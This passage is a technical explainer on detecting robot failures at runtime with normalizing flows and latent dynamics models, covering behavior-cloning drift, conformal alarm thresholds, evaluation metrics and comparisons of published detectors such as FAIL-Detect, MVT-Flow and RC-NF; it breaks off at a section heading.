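# Normalizing flows and latent dynamics models for detecting unsafe robot states before failure

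## What a robot monitor does and the two kinds of model it can use

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a robot's controller and raises an alarm when the robot looks likely to fail. The controllers covered here are learned policies, neural networks that turn what the robot senses into its next actions. Most are trained on recordings of people doing the task. A learned policy can fold a towel or pick up a surgical needle, but it becomes unreliable in states unlike those in its training data. Such states are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. The monitor has to raise the alarm during the run (one attempt at a task), while there is still time to intervene.

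Researchers have built such monitors on two kinds of model in particular. A normalizing flow assigns a probability density to the robot's current state, and the monitor treats a low density as suspicious. A latent dynamics model, or world model, predicts the next camera and sensor readings in compressed form. Both can learn from successful runs alone, which is useful because failures are expensive to stage and hard to list in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single policy failing at one simple task, putting a square piece on a peg, in six ways that range from dropping the piece early to leaving it slightly tilted.

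### Why a policy trained on demonstrations drifts

The usual way to train such a policy is behavior cloning. A person performs the task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. The network then learns, through supervised learning, to output the person's action when given the matching sensor readings. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such demonstrations for each of two tasks on a real surgical robot.

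Most current policies output a short sequence of actions, called a "chunk", instead of one action at a time. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk without consulting its sensors again. In leading systems this can last half a second to a second, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). During that time, a monitor that checks every camera frame has information the policy is not using.

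A policy trained by behavior cloning learns only from states that the demonstrator visited. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next, and a small error can move the robot into a state that no demonstration contains, where the policy is more likely to err again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this well-known weakness back to Pomerleau's 1988 work, which introduced imitation learning.

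Suppose a policy errs on one step in a thousand, measured on the demonstrator's states, and the task takes 100 steps. If the robot always stayed in such states, it would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. But after a mistake at step 10, the one-in-a-thousand rate no longer applies, and in the worst case the remaining 90 steps all go wrong too. Because a mistake at any step can lead to mistakes at all later steps, the expected total can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of T²ε mistakes for a task of T steps and an error rate of ε. Here that is 10 mistakes, a hundred times the 0.1 expected if the robot stayed in the demonstrator's states. Some problems do show this quadratic growth.

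The quadratic bound suits problems with discrete choices, such as chess moves, but robots' motor commands are continuous, and later theory shows that errors can grow faster in that setting. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy. Action chunks and diffusion policies (which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample) did better than plain behavior cloning in the same simulation, and cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread out enough.

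In DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, the policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and these answers are added to the training data. The process then repeats. This brings the growth in error back to roughly linear when the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, but an expert must be available to label the new states. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) lists DAgger with two other ways of widening the data, injecting noise during demonstrations and having humans intervene during deployment. It treats runtime monitors as a further remedy that leaves the policy unchanged.

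Besides drift, changes that the policy didn't cause can make a state unfamiliar, such as someone bumping the camera or a green towel appearing when every towel in the demonstrations was white or gray. Policies also make errors in states that look ordinary. Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors affect how long a chunk the robot should execute, but that in their experiments a difference in memory mattered more. People rely on memory when they demonstrate a task, while most policies receive only the last frame or two. A policy with so little context can choose wrongly in a scene that the demonstrations cover well, and a detector of unfamiliar scenes would not flag the error.

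### What the alarm is and who answers it

At each step, a typical monitor computes an anomaly score, which is higher when the robot's state looks more suspect, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The monitor doesn't act on the alarm itself, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robotics, notes that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene.

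The simplest intervention is to stop the robot. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately, braking and then cutting the power, and braking with the power left on. None is always safe. *Physical AI* gives the examples of a robot that drops its load when it loses power and a legged robot that falls when it freezes mid-stride.

Other systems call a person. The monitor in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) alerts a human, who watches the robot and decides whether to take over. If the handover takes longer than the time left before failure, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

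An alarm can also go to another program. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm that was to put a ball into an open drawer. When the drawer closed unexpectedly, the alarm paused the arm and triggered a request to a human or a language model for a new plan, which was to open the drawer first. When the ball ended up back on the table, the plan was still valid, so the alarm sent the arm back toward its starting position to try again. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a walking humanoid that switches to a fallback policy for balancing when the monitor's model rates the state as unrecoverable or when that rating is too uncertain.

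How good a monitor has to be depends on who or what responds to its alarms. A false alarm that makes an arm retry wastes seconds, but one that interrupts a surgeon or summons a supervisor who is watching several robots is much more disruptive. The lead time, which is the interval between the alarm and the failure, must also be at least as long as the response takes.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow estimates how probable a given state is under the training data. Because any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, the estimate has to be a density, meaning probability per unit of length, area, or volume.

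Take a case with a single number. Suppose a robot reports the gap between its gripper fingers in centimeters, and in successful runs, while it holds a certain block, the readings follow a bell curve with mean 2 and scale (standard deviation) 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the scale turns a reading x into z = (x − 2)/0.5, and z then follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and scale 1, whose density anyone can compute. One correction remains. The map stretches the line: two readings 1 cm apart land 2 units apart in z. The same probability therefore occupies twice the length in z that it does in x, and the density in x must be twice the density in z. In logarithms,

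$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|, \qquad \log p_Z(z) = -0.919 - \frac{z^2}{2}, \qquad \log\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right| = \log 2 = 0.693.$$

For a reading of 2.2 cm, z is 0.4, and the log density is −0.919 − 0.08 + 0.693, or about −0.31. For a reading of 4 cm, z is 4, and the log density is −0.919 − 8 + 0.693, or about −8.23. The probability density at the second reading is about 2,750 times lower than at the first. The block may be gone and the fingers wide open. A flow-based monitor can use the negative log density as its anomaly score, which is 0.31 for the first reading and 8.23 for the second.

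The absolute values mean little because they depend on the units. If the measurements had been in millimeters, the first log density would have been −2.61 instead of −0.31 for the same physical state. A score is high or low only relative to the scores of ordinary runs in the same units.

A real state has many dimensions and no convenient bell shape. The gripper alone produces two clusters of readings, open and closed. A normalizing flow keeps the procedure of the example and replaces the subtraction and division with an invertible neural network. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, the standard review, give the general formula. If f is the map from data x to noise z, then

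$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

J_f is the Jacobian, the table of all partial derivatives of f. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small volume around x, and it has the same role as the factor 2 above. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) labels the two terms "base-space log-density" and "volume correction". Papamakarios and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a flow can represent any well-behaved distribution, even though it always uses the same simple kind of noise.

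A normalizing flow gets this flexibility by chaining many simple invertible steps. The chain is invertible if every step is, and the log volume corrections of the steps add up. "Flow" refers to the path that samples take through the chain, and "normalizing" refers to the direction that turns data into normally distributed (bell-curve) noise. Large determinants are generally slow to compute, so practical designs use steps whose determinants are quick to compute, commonly coupling layers.

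Training maximizes the average log density of the training data. The first term of the formula rewards the network for mapping the data toward the center of the noise distribution. The second penalizes it for squeezing all the data into one point, which would otherwise be an easy way to score well. Training uses no examples of failure. A conditional flow works the same way but takes extra inputs, so it gives the density of one variable given another, such as the movement of an object given the pose of the arm.

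Because a flow is invertible, the noise must have as many dimensions as the data, so the flow cannot compress the data. A small color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to whether the robot is about to drop something. Designers therefore often run the flow on a summary of the image.

### Encoders and latent dynamics models

The network that produces such a summary is called an encoder, and the summary is called the latent state. In Huang and colleagues' system, the encoder turns an image of the size just mentioned into a block of 16 × 16 × 8 numbers, 2,048 in all. It keeps the information that was useful for its training objective and drops the rest, which may include something that matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot nearing an obstacle hidden from view.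 If the latent state no longer includes the obstacle's position, every prediction based on it will show a clear path.

A latent dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The encoder computes the latent state z_t from the observations up to time t, and the model gives a probability distribution, usually written p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t), where a_t is the action. (This z is a compressed scene, not the flow's noise.) Recorded runs already contain the training data, since each consecutive pair of moments, with the action between them, is one example. Predicting a latent state of 2,048 numbers takes far less computation than predicting a whole image, which helps the monitor keep pace with the robot.

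To look several steps ahead, the monitor feeds the model its own output. In Liu and colleagues' system, an encoder turns the current camera images and joint readings into a latent state. The policy, which the team trained to work from the same latent states, proposes an action, and the dynamics model predicts the latent state that would follow. The policy then proposes an action for that predicted state, and the cycle continues for 10 steps without moving the robot. The dynamics model draws a random sample at each prediction, so repeated runs can produce different futures. The monitor generates 200 possible futures and averages its assessments of them. It can then raise an alarm about a state the robot has not reached yet.

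Such a simulation has the same weakness as the policy it simulates. Each predicted state is slightly off and the next prediction starts from it, so errors accumulate over the imagined run, as Wang and colleagues note. The simulation may be trustworthy for ten steps but not for a hundred.

The 200 futures may also differ from one another, either because the outcome is random or because the model lacks relevant data. A ball on the edge of a table, for example, may roll left or right, and more data won't make the direction predictable. But if the training data contains nothing like the present scene, the model's predictions are effectively guesses. This uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty, and it is the kind a monitor should measure because it indicates an unfamiliar state. Separating it from randomness requires additional methods.

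### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Whichever score a monitor uses, it needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With no failures to learn from, the threshold must come from successful runs. The standard method is conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee without assuming a particular shape for the scores' distribution. The resulting threshold is called a conformal threshold.

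Huang and colleagues apply the rule in its simplest form. They run the trained policy until it has completed the task successfully 19 times, and they use none of these runs to train the detector. They keep only the highest score from each run. They want at most 5 percent of future successful runs to set off an alarm, so the rule sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 scores.

If a new successful run is recorded under the same conditions as the 19 calibration runs, and nothing distinguishes it from them (statisticians call such runs exchangeable), its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest, and it exceeds the threshold only if it does. In general, with N calibration runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the maximum with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.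 For N = 19 and α = 0.05, the rank is exactly 19. With 18 runs the rank would also be 19, which is more than the number of runs, so a 5 percent guarantee requires at least 19 runs. A 1 percent guarantee requires at least 99.

Using the maximum of each run is essential because a run of 300 steps offers 300 opportunities for a false alarm, and a threshold that falsely flagged 5 percent of individual steps could interrupt nearly every run. Xu and colleagues also vary the threshold during the run, since some phases of a task are more variable than others.

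The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 19 runs one might have collected. With a threshold at the largest of the 19 maxima, about one set in seven gives an actual false-alarm rate above 10 percent. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the detector that used the wrist camera gave false alarms on 2 of 80 successful runs, well within the target, but both were among the 20 successful runs of a single task.

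The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated their detectors on ordinary runs and then started a real robot from altered scenes, such as a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Most of the detectors did worse in these scenes, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones.

The calibration rule does not limit how many failures a detector misses, so even a detector whose score never changes would satisfy it. Huang and colleagues ran the same method with the same calibration rule on two cameras. The wrist camera's detector caught 95.6 percent of the failures, while the fixed camera's detector caught 46.2 percent and gave no false alarms.

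### Measuring a detector

In the measures that follow, a failure is a "positive" and a success a "negative".

- The true positive rate is the share of failed runs that set off an alarm.
- The false positive rate is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm; the true negative rate is one minus this.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, equals the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success.

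Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy can make a useless detector look good. If 90 of 100 runs succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm has 90 percent accuracy but only 50 percent balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss. An AUC of 0.5 likewise means chance performance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would perform at the one threshold an operator has to choose.

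Figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Xu and colleagues count whole runs, while Zhou and colleagues label the part of a run before an anomaly as normal and the part after it as abnormal, so one run contributes to both classes. *Physical AI* points out a further difficulty with monitors in real use. If an alarm leads to an intervention and the run then succeeds, the success does not show that the alarm was false.

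### Where researchers disagree

The proposed monitors differ in whether they check the robot's present state or a predicted future one. Xu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues score the present state with a normalizing flow or a similar model, and treat a scene as a sign of trouble if it would be improbable in a successful run. This method is fast and needs no forecast. Liu and colleagues object that such a detector judges only the current state and cannot identify a failure before it becomes unavoidable, so they predict future states and check those.

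Other monitors use the dynamics model but raise a warning when its prediction is uncertain or turns out to be wrong. Huang and colleagues check for wrong predictions by comparing them with what happens next. They argue that some failures never produce a strange-looking frame, only a strange transition between ordinary ones, and that uncertainty measures the model's confidence but doesn't show whether the run is going as it should.

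The last option is to monitor the policy instead of the scene. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor that looks for inconsistency in the policy's behavior from moment to moment, with a slower check on whether the task is progressing. It also needs no failure data. Successive plans that contradict each other about the same second of motion indicate a problem with the policy, even if the scene looks normal. Huang and colleagues argue, however, that signals from the actions alone can miss a failure that begins outside the policy, such as when a cable-driven instrument does not move as commanded.

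## The case for density models: flows fitted to successful runs

One reason to fit density models to successful runs is that failures are hard to collect. An ordinary classifier needs recordings labeled as successes and failures, but nobody can list every failure in advance, and staging failures endangers the robot and its surroundings, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Xu and colleagues add that a classifier trained on one set of failures may not recognize others. They mention an earlier project that needed about 2,000 extra trajectories, roughly two hours of robot time, to train its classifier. A newly installed industrial robot has no recorded faults, and, as Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2023) point out in *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*, later faults may come from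 wear or from unforeseen changes in its surroundings.

Successful runs are easy to get because the policy learned from them. Xu and colleagues reason that if the training data contains only successes, a run that goes wrong lies outside its distribution, and a model of that distribution can detect this. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) argue more generally that a robot can deviate from a task in unlimited ways. They reason that the demonstrations define what is normal, so a detector can treat any deviation as an anomaly. This approach is usually called one-class learning, and normalizing flows suit it well.

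Proponents know that an improbable scene can be harmless. Rolland et al. give the example of a fly landing on the table. Rolland et al. and Römer et al. therefore add a second check before raising the alarm, while Xu et al. rely on the score and its threshold.

### Earlier detectors, 2017 to 2023

Researchers have built such detectors for navigation as well as manipulation. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave a camera-guided robot an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated using its neural network and drove 50 percent faster than a cautious baseline. In scenes with a high novelty score, it returned to the cautious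 behavior and could safely collect training data.

*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter, 2020) applied a normalizing flow to a similar problem on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Shape alone is a poor guide to outdoor terrain, since deep mud looks flat and tall grass looks like an obstacle. The team steered ANYmal through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. Software located every safe foothold in the camera images and cut out a small patch around it, which produced 10,000 examples of safe ground without manual labeling. An encoder reduced each patch to a short vector, and the flow learned the density of those vectors.

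The team tested the detector at a training site for search and rescue, where they could set up hazards such as a controlled fire. The best version used color, depth and the direction each surface faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.951. A plain autoencoder with the same inputs reached 0.945. The flow's advantage was larger with only color and depth, where it scored 0.846 and the autoencoder scored 0.639. With color alone, the same version of the flow scored 0.643. The detector identified fire, which was not in its training data, as unknown. It also rejected tall grass, because the training data contained only short grass.

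A detector with an AUC of about 0.85 can still be hard to use. Wellhausen and colleagues tested the flow at a threshold where only 5 percent of dangerous patches passed as safe. With color and depth as inputs, it recognized only 43 percent of the safe patches, so a robot that relied on it would have avoided most of the ground it could walk on. Adding training data from rain and twilight raised this percentage considerably.

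Their training results also show that a better fit to the successful runs doesn't guarantee a better detector. The best version kept the encoder fixed while the flow trained. When the team trained the encoder along with the flow, the likelihood of the training data rose but detection got worse. In one variant, the AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.504, which is about chance. They suspect that the encoder learned to ignore parts of the input that were hard to model, because the flow can more easily assign high likelihood to a simpler set of vectors.

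Brockmann and colleagues moved from camera images to a robot arm's mechanical and electrical signals. In their dataset, voraus-AD, an industrial arm picks up a can from a conveyor belt and puts it down at a fixed spot. The arm runs a conventional program, not a learned policy. Each run lasts about 11 seconds and yields recordings of 130 signals, such as joint positions, torques and motor currents. The training set has 948 normal runs. The test set has 419 normal runs and 755 runs with one of 12 kinds of deliberate fault. The team chose subtle faults, such as the arm brushing a hanging cable, foam adding friction to a joint, or the can being too light, because the safety systems built into such arms already react to large deviations.

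Their detector, MVT-Flow, is a chain of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂. It leaves the first half unchanged and uses it to decide how to stretch and shift the second:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \cdot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1), \qquad \log\left|\det J\right| = \sum_i s_i(x_1).$$

The functions s and t can be any neural networks, because inverting the layer does not require inverting them. To undo the layer, one reads x₁ directly from y₁, recomputes s and t, subtracts t and divides by e^s. The volume correction is the sum of the stretching exponents. The halves then swap roles so that every number is transformed. In MVT-Flow, each half contains 65 of the 130 signals over the whole run, and s and t come from small networks that slide along the time axis. The flow can therefore learn how signals normally move together, for example which torque goes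 with which motor current.

MVT-Flow reached an average AUC of 0.936 across the 12 kinds of fault. The closest competitor, an older statistical technique called a hidden Markov model, reached 0.874, and an LSTM-VAE, a type of autoencoder for time series, reached 0.867. But the hidden Markov model was better at detecting light collisions with foam and cables and at noticing a can of the wrong weight. When the gripper missed the can altogether, simply comparing each run with the most similar training run separated faulty from normal runs perfectly, while MVT-Flow scored 0.953. Another flow, which linked the signals through a learned graph, averaged only 0.799, less than a plain autoencoder, so MVT-Flow's advantage came from its particular design and not from using a flow.

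MVT-Flow also scores a run only after it ends, which suits quality control better than intervention. Kang, You and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-time Anomaly Detection Method for Robots*, tested it on the same dataset under conditions closer to live monitoring. They cut the recordings into overlapping 1.5-second windows and kept only the 12 torque signals, reasoning that cheap robots have few sensors. MVT-Flow's average AUC was then 0.843. Their own model, an autoencoder that contains a flow and detects anomalies by reconstruction error, reached 0.892. The gap was widest on light collisions, where their model scored 0.874 and MVT-Flow scored 0.677.

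With all 130 signals, the order reversed, and MVT-Flow scored 0.918 to the new model's 0.773. In windows sampled 50 times a second, the new model led by 0.871 to 0.774 when trained on all 948 runs, but the two were nearly level, at 0.762 and 0.753, when trained on an eighth of them. The better detector on voraus-AD thus depends on how many signals and normal training runs are available.

### From an observation to a score

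Xu and colleagues applied density models to learned manipulation policies in a system called FAIL-Detect, which consists of a score and a threshold that varies over the run. They tried nine scores, two of which, logpO and logpZO, come from the same normalizing flow.

The flow is trained on the same demonstrations as the policy and takes the same observations as input. An encoder, trained jointly with the policy, turns the camera images into a list of features, and the system adds the robot's own readings, such as joint positions and whether the gripper is open. Each observation covers the last two time steps and contains 274 numbers for a simple simulated task and 6,732 for the harder of the two real tasks.

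This flow is continuous and uses a single network, f, rather than a chain of separate layers. The network assigns a velocity to every location in observation space at every time s between 0 and 1. A point that starts at an observation at s = 0 and follows these velocities should reach a location typical of random noise by s = 1.

Xu and colleagues train the network by flow matching. They take an observation O from a demonstration, draw a random noise vector Z, and pick a random moment s. They then find the point that lies that fraction of the way along the straight line from O to Z. Given this point and s, the network has to output the direction of the line:

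$$O[s] = O + s\,(Z - O), \qquad f(O[s],\, s) \approx Z - O.$$

Many lines pass near any location, each from a different pair of observation and noise, so the network learns their average direction, and these averages define the motion.

The first score, logpO, is the log density of the observation, with low values counting as suspect. If x(s) is the path that starts at O and follows the velocities, then

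$$\log p(O) = \log p_Z(x(1)) + \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} f(x(s),\, s)\, ds.$$

The divergence, div f, is the rate at which a small volume around the moving point grows. Adding it up along the path gives the volume correction, just as the log determinant does in a flow made of layers. It also takes the most computation. For the towel-folding task, where an observation has 4,176 numbers, an exact calculation needs 4,176 derivatives at every point along the path. Estimates based on random sampling take less computation but are noisy. Xu and colleagues expected logpO to do worse in high dimensions because the divergence is hard to estimate.

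The second score, logpZO, leaves the correction out. It moves the observation to the noise end and measures how far from the center it lands. The density of the noise falls as the squared distance from the center grows, so a large squared length means that the endpoint would be improbable as noise. In the team's step-by-step description, the whole move takes a single step:

$$\hat Z = O + f(O,\, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2.$$

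In the earlier gripper-gap example, readings of 2.2 and 4 cm became 0.4 and 4 on the noise scale, with squared lengths of 0.16 and 16. Leaving out the correction doesn't affect the ranking there, because that flow stretches the whole line by the same factor of 2. A flow for real observations stretches some regions more than others, so logpO and logpZO can rank two observations differently. The single step also matters because, at the start of the path, the observation doesn't determine which noise vector it was paired with in training. The network can only output an average direction there, so the result may not be a likelihood at all.

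The practical appeal of logpZO is that it takes one pass through one network and no derivatives.

### An alarm level that follows the task

A score's normal level changes during a run. Reaching toward an object looks much the same every time, while grasping varies with the object's position. A fixed threshold has to be above the normal scores of the most variable phase, so it will miss trouble in the less variable ones. Xu and colleagues therefore divide successful runs of the trained policy into two groups and use them to compute a separate alarm level for each time step.

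From the first group they compute the mean score at each step, μ_t, and usually also a typical spread at each step, σ_t. The spread is the largest deviation from the mean at that step, after they set aside the most extreme runs. (For some of the hardware tests they used a constant spread.) The second group sets the height of the band. For each of its runs, they find the moment at which the score rises furthest above the mean, measured in units of the spread, and keep that one number. The 95th percentile of these numbers is h, and the alarm level at step t is

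$$\text{alarm level}_t = \mu_t + h\,\sigma_t.$$

Suppose h is 1.5. At a step where scores have a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5, the alarm sounds above 3.75. At a more variable step, with a mean of 8 and a spread of 2, it sounds above 11. A score of 9 would therefore trigger the alarm at the first step but not at the second.

Because h comes from each run's worst moment, the 5 percent false-alarm limit applies to whole runs, as with the single threshold described earlier. Guaranteeing that limit also requires at least 19 runs in the second group. The team had far more in simulation, where the task of putting a square piece on a peg used 269 successful runs to set the mean and 629 to set the height. On the real robots, the second group had between 12 and 23 runs. Several of the hardware bands were based on fewer than 19, so they are reasonable alarm levels but lack the formal guarantee.

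The time-varying band accounts for some of the gap in the main results between the flow-based scores and STAC, their main rival in the study. STAC samples many possible plans from the policy at each step and checks whether they agree with the plans from the step before. It originally used a constant threshold, and the main comparison kept it that way. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC their band in an extra experiment, its weighted accuracy on the square-piece task doubled from 0.38 to 0.76. Its accuracy rose in five of eight settings and fell in three.

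### The experiments

The simulated tests used four tasks from Robomimic, a public benchmark for robot manipulation. In Square, an arm puts a square piece on a peg. In Can, an arm moves a soda can from one bin to another. In Transport, one arm hands a hammer to another. In Toolhang, an arm assembles a small frame from several parts. The team left out a fifth task, Lift, because the policies never failed at it. Each task had an ordinary version and a shifted one, in which the camera jumped up 10 cm early in the run, as if someone had bumped it.

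For each task, Xu and colleagues recorded 1,000 test runs under ordinary conditions and 2,000 with the shifted camera, using a policy trained by flow matching. The detector also uses flow matching, but it is a separate network that models observations rather than actions. They also tested a diffusion policy, which generates actions more slowly, on 125 and 250 runs respectively. Failure rates varied widely across settings. The flow-matching policy completed Toolhang in 77 percent of ordinary runs and 53 percent of shifted ones. It completed Can in 98 percent of ordinary runs, so only about 20 of those 1,000 runs failed.

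The hardware tests used a station with two robot arms and two tasks. One was to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. The other was to set a fallen cup upright, wipe up the spill and put the towel back. Besides testing the crumpled towel with a spatula next to it and the green towel, the team had a person pull the towel out of place after the first fold. Some demonstrations included recoveries from such a pull, so the policy could still succeed.

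Most hardware settings had 50 test runs when the alarm band was set using ordinary runs, and 20 when it was set using runs in the changed scene. These samples are small, and some contain very few failures. In one set of 20 runs with the green towel, the policy failed only twice, so a detector that misses one of those failures loses 25 points of balanced accuracy.

### How accurate the scores were

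Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on hardware when the best candidate score was picked separately for each setting. Someone who installs a monitor has to choose one score in advance and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The simulation tests gave 16 comparisons for ranking the individual scores, one for each combination of four tasks, two conditions, and two accuracy measures. One measure was balanced accuracy, and the other weights the true positive and true negative rates by the shares of successes and failures. The 16 comparisons are not independent because both measures come from the same runs. The hardware tests gave 12 comparisons of the same kind.

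Two scores besides logpZO and STAC matter for the comparison. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network on data from successful runs to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialized network, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input. PCA-kmeans compresses the training observations, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster center.

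| Score | Simulation: in top three (of 16) | Simulation: first | Hardware: in top three (of 12) | Hardware: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

In simulation, logpZO ranked first 9 times according to a figure caption in the paper and 10 times according to the text. By either count, it came first more often than all the other scores combined. It also missed the top three in 5 of the 16 comparisons, so it is the best single choice in this study but not a safe choice for every task. RND, which does not estimate a density, was nearly as consistent. These results are good evidence for learning from successes alone, but weaker evidence that the method has to estimate a density.

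STAC is missing from the hardware results because it was too slow. For each time step it samples 256 plans from the policy, which took 1.45 seconds on a workstation graphics card. A policy may carry out a chunk of actions in half a second to a second, so STAC can finish its check after the robot has finished the chunk. Computing logpZO took 0.04 seconds on Square, fast enough for about 25 checks a second, and 0.033 seconds on Transport. In most simulated settings logpZO was also among the quickest to raise the alarm, though that comparison doesn't show how long before the failure the alarm came.

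### Tests by other groups

Two other groups have since compared logpZO with their own detectors. Such comparisons tend to favor the detector built by the group running them, but these cover tasks that Xu and colleagues did not choose.

Rolland and colleagues compared both flow scores on BotFails, a dataset they recorded with a small robot arm on ten household and industrial tasks, and on a soldering task that a learned policy carried out. They labeled individual camera frames as normal or anomalous, counting harmless anomalies as well as failures. The AUC was 0.652 for logpZO and 0.583 for logpO on BotFails, and 0.826 and 0.762 on soldering. This supports the expectation that the score without the divergence would work better in high dimensions.

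The results are less favorable to flows in general. An autoencoder, which was no better than chance on BotFails, reached 0.811 on soldering, well above logpO and close to logpZO. The method that Rolland and colleagues propose uses no flow and did best on both, with 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering. It stores the mean and spread of image features at each moment of the demonstrations and measures how much a new frame would have to change to match the closest moment. Modeling success and flagging departures from it worked in this test, but a much simpler model beat the flow.

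Römer and colleagues tested logpZO on three simulated and two real tasks, with only 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task for both training and calibration. They summed each score over a short window of recent steps, because single odd frames otherwise caused too many false alarms, and used the window length and threshold type that worked best overall for each method. On average, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for STAC and 0.78 for their own detector, which raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are unusually uncertain.

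The average covers a wide range of scores. When a mobile robot pushed a chair to a target, logpZO scored 0.92. When a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, it scored 0.55, little better than chance, while STAC scored 0.71. A lack of data doesn't explain the lower score, since the block task had 50 successful runs and the chair task had 10. Römer and colleagues argue that a detector that uses only observations can miss early warnings in the actions, which determine what happens next.

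### What the score responds to

A good detector should react to the event that ruins the task, and some examples from Xu and colleagues are encouraging. The score jumped when the piece slipped out of the gripper on Square and when the arms dropped the hammer during the handover on Transport. On the real robot, it rose above the band when the second fold of the towel failed. An engineer could use these jumps to find the moments worth reviewing in a long recording.

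However, Xu and colleagues also report that the learned scores sometimes rely more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper is open or closed, than on the images. A gripper reading could reveal the slipped piece and the dropped hammer without a camera. But a badly folded towel may leave the gripper readings normal, and a detector that relies on them would be slow to flag the error. Wellhausen and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they trained their encoder along with the flow, with the density no longer reflecting part of the input. A single density over images and robot readings doesn't control how much each contributes to the score. It also doesn't measure whether the scene fits what the robot is doing at that moment. An open gripper and a flat towel are both common in successful runs, but not when the robot should be mid-fold.

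## Flows conditioned on the robot's state and its task

Whether an object is moving normally often depends on what the arm is doing and what its task is, so a scene can be wrong even when each part of it is familiar, because the combination is wrong. A book moving toward the left compartment of a desk caddy is fine if the instruction names that compartment, but a mistake if it names the back one. A stationary mug is normal while the gripper descends toward it, but not while the gripper rises after closing.

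Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, define conditional anomaly detection as finding unusual values of some variables given the values of the others. They applied it to hospital records, where a treatment may be generally common but unusual for a patient in a particular condition.

Suppose that when a robot lifts a block successfully, the gripper rises about 10 cm over a short window, and the block rises by the same amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the gripper rises 10 cm and the block stays put, the grasp has failed. A model of the block's movement alone would give the stationary block a high density, because blocks stand still for most of a run. But the block is 20 standard deviations below where it should be given the gripper's movement, so a model conditioned on that movement would give it a very low density.

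A joint density over both movements would also be low here, so a flow like FAIL-Detect's could in principle detect the failure. Zhou and colleagues argue that it detects such failures poorly in practice because it combines image features and robot readings into a single input, where they interfere with each other. Their detector, RC-NF (robot-conditioned normalizing flow), models only the objects' movement, conditioned on the robot's state and the task.

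### What goes into RC-NF

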